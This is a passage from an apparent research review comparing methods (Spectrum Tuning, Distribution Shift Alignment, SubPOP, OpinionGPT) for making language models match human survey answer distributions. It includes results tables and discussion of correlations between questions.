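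The table compares each base model with its developer's instruction-tuned version and with a Spectrum-Tuned version. The first measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better. The second is how often a model's top answer matched that of a particular World Values Survey respondent, after the model had been given some of that person's other answers. Neither test used data from the training sources.

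| Model family | Divergence, base / instruction-tuned / Spectrum | Accuracy on individuals, base / instruction-tuned / Spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 / 0.270 / 0.077 | 42.1% / 40.4% / 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 / 0.274 / 0.090 | 41.1% / 40.6% / 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 / 0.163 / 0.091 | 41.6% / 39.4% / 41.7% |

The Spectrum models have the highest accuracy in all three families and the lowest divergence in two, with a near tie in the third. This is the best evidence that one model can do well on both kinds of score. Most of the differences in accuracy are small, though, and accuracy in predicting individuals' answers is not the same as majority agreement. The two are related because the best single guess about a person is the most common answer among people who have answered like them so far.

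Across all seven datasets of answer distributions, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Sorensen and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to outperform base models on unseen datasets. SubPOP had already done so on the General Social Survey, but only for poll questions. When prompted without examples, the Spectrum models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models.

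In this study, ordinary instruction tuning significantly lowered the accuracy of models' top answers in 35 of 76 comparisons on the team's own tasks and raised it in 7. That fits Binz and colleagues' finding that tuning lowered the share of matched responses. It fits less well with *Modular Pluralism*, where GPT-3.5 Turbo matched groups' modal answers more often than davinci-002 did. The Spectrum tests supply examples of a person's answers, which base models may use better than tuned models do.

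On eight general-ability benchmarks, instruction tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. Spectrum Tuning kept general ability at about the base model's level, below the instruction-tuned versions. The Spectrum models also often missed exact requests such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best chat answer and matching a distribution conflict so much that developers will need separate models for each. Their results don't prove this, but they don't include a model that does both.

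### Learning how groups differ

Anyone who fine-tunes a model on survey data could instead use the answer shares in that data directly. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, used those shares as the baseline. They sampled 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from each of five surveys from Europe, China and around the world, and treated the full survey as the truth.

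The Distribution Shift Alignment method has two stages. The first trains the model to match the sample's answer shares for each narrow group, defined by a combination of traits such as age, sex and political interest. Many of these groups have only a handful of respondents, so their shares are mostly noise. The second stage uses the differences between groups. Suppose 15 rural women and 900 urban women rated their government from 0 to 10, and across many other pairs of groups, rural people's ratings were about a point lower than urban people's. The method shifts the urban women's distribution down by a point and trains the model to move its answers for rural women towards the result. It measures the shift separately at different points of the distribution, and it adjusts only the smaller group of each pair.

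The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the full surveys. The distances aren't scaled to run from 0 to 1, so they can't be compared with SubPOP's.

| Source of the estimate | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model without survey training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The sample's own shares, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Model trained by SubPOP's method | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
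| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Training with SubPOP's method lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 0.951 to 0.139, slightly worse than the raw sample's 0.135. The method beat the sample for only 48% to 63% of groups, depending on the survey. Distribution Shift Alignment beat the sample for 94% to 99% of groups, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs 53% to 69% fewer real respondents for the same accuracy.

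The comparison is slightly unfair to SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues built to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, where no sample of answers exists. Huang and colleagues also tested that case, using unseen World Values Survey questions and countries. SubPOP's method cut Llama 3 8B's distance from 0.103 to 0.080, and Huang and colleagues' method cut it to 0.069.

Huang and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that background traits are independent, which isn't true of real populations. The method still worked on their data, and they can't say exactly why. A harder test would be a trait that moves opinion in opposite directions in different groups, as religion might among the young and the old.

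The study rejected accuracy on the top answer as unsuitable for judging simulated distributions, and it didn't test general ability. The reason for rejecting accuracy is fair given the study's purpose, but a pollster usually wants to know which option leads. If a group's sample put the wrong option ahead, a corrected distribution might return the right one to the lead. The study had the data to check this.

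### Answers that go together

All these methods score one question at a time. Suppose half of a population supports only policy A and the other half supports only policy B. A model that independently answers yes to each question half the time matches the population's shares on both questions. But a quarter of its simulated respondents support both policies and another quarter support neither, so the total variation distance between its answer pairs and the population's is 0.5.

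*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, reports a test of this kind on 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The researchers compared two ways of getting Phi-3 mini, a small tuned model from Microsoft, to express a group's views. One was a prompt telling it to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that an earlier team had fine-tuned on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

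OpinionGPT was closer than the prompted model to people's answer shares for eight of the ten groups. Averaged over the four kinds of group (political, geographic, gender and age), its distance from those shares was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for the prompted model. The prompted model gave the same answer all 500 times on 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, while OpinionGPT did so on 25. However, OpinionGPT often exaggerated how much people in a group disagree.

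The researchers then calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rise and fall together, and compared this pattern with the one in people's answers. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

| Source of the answers | Correlation with the human pattern, questions | Correlation with the human pattern, topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
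| Prompted model | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT is closer to people than the prompted model on single questions, but further from them on how answers to different questions go together. Once the questions are grouped into 12 topics, OpinionGPT does no better than shuffled data. However, its errors in the size of the correlations between questions were slightly smaller (0.638 against 0.679). Both models fall far short of the human ceiling.

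The test is also less demanding than the example of the two policies. Its correlations are between the averages of ten groups, some of which overlap, so a model could get them right without producing a believable individual. The study had no simulated individuals to examine because the models answered each question separately. The researchers suggest having a model answer a whole questionnaire in sequence, with its earlier answers in view, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with the census. None of these studies did this with a model trained to match answer shares.
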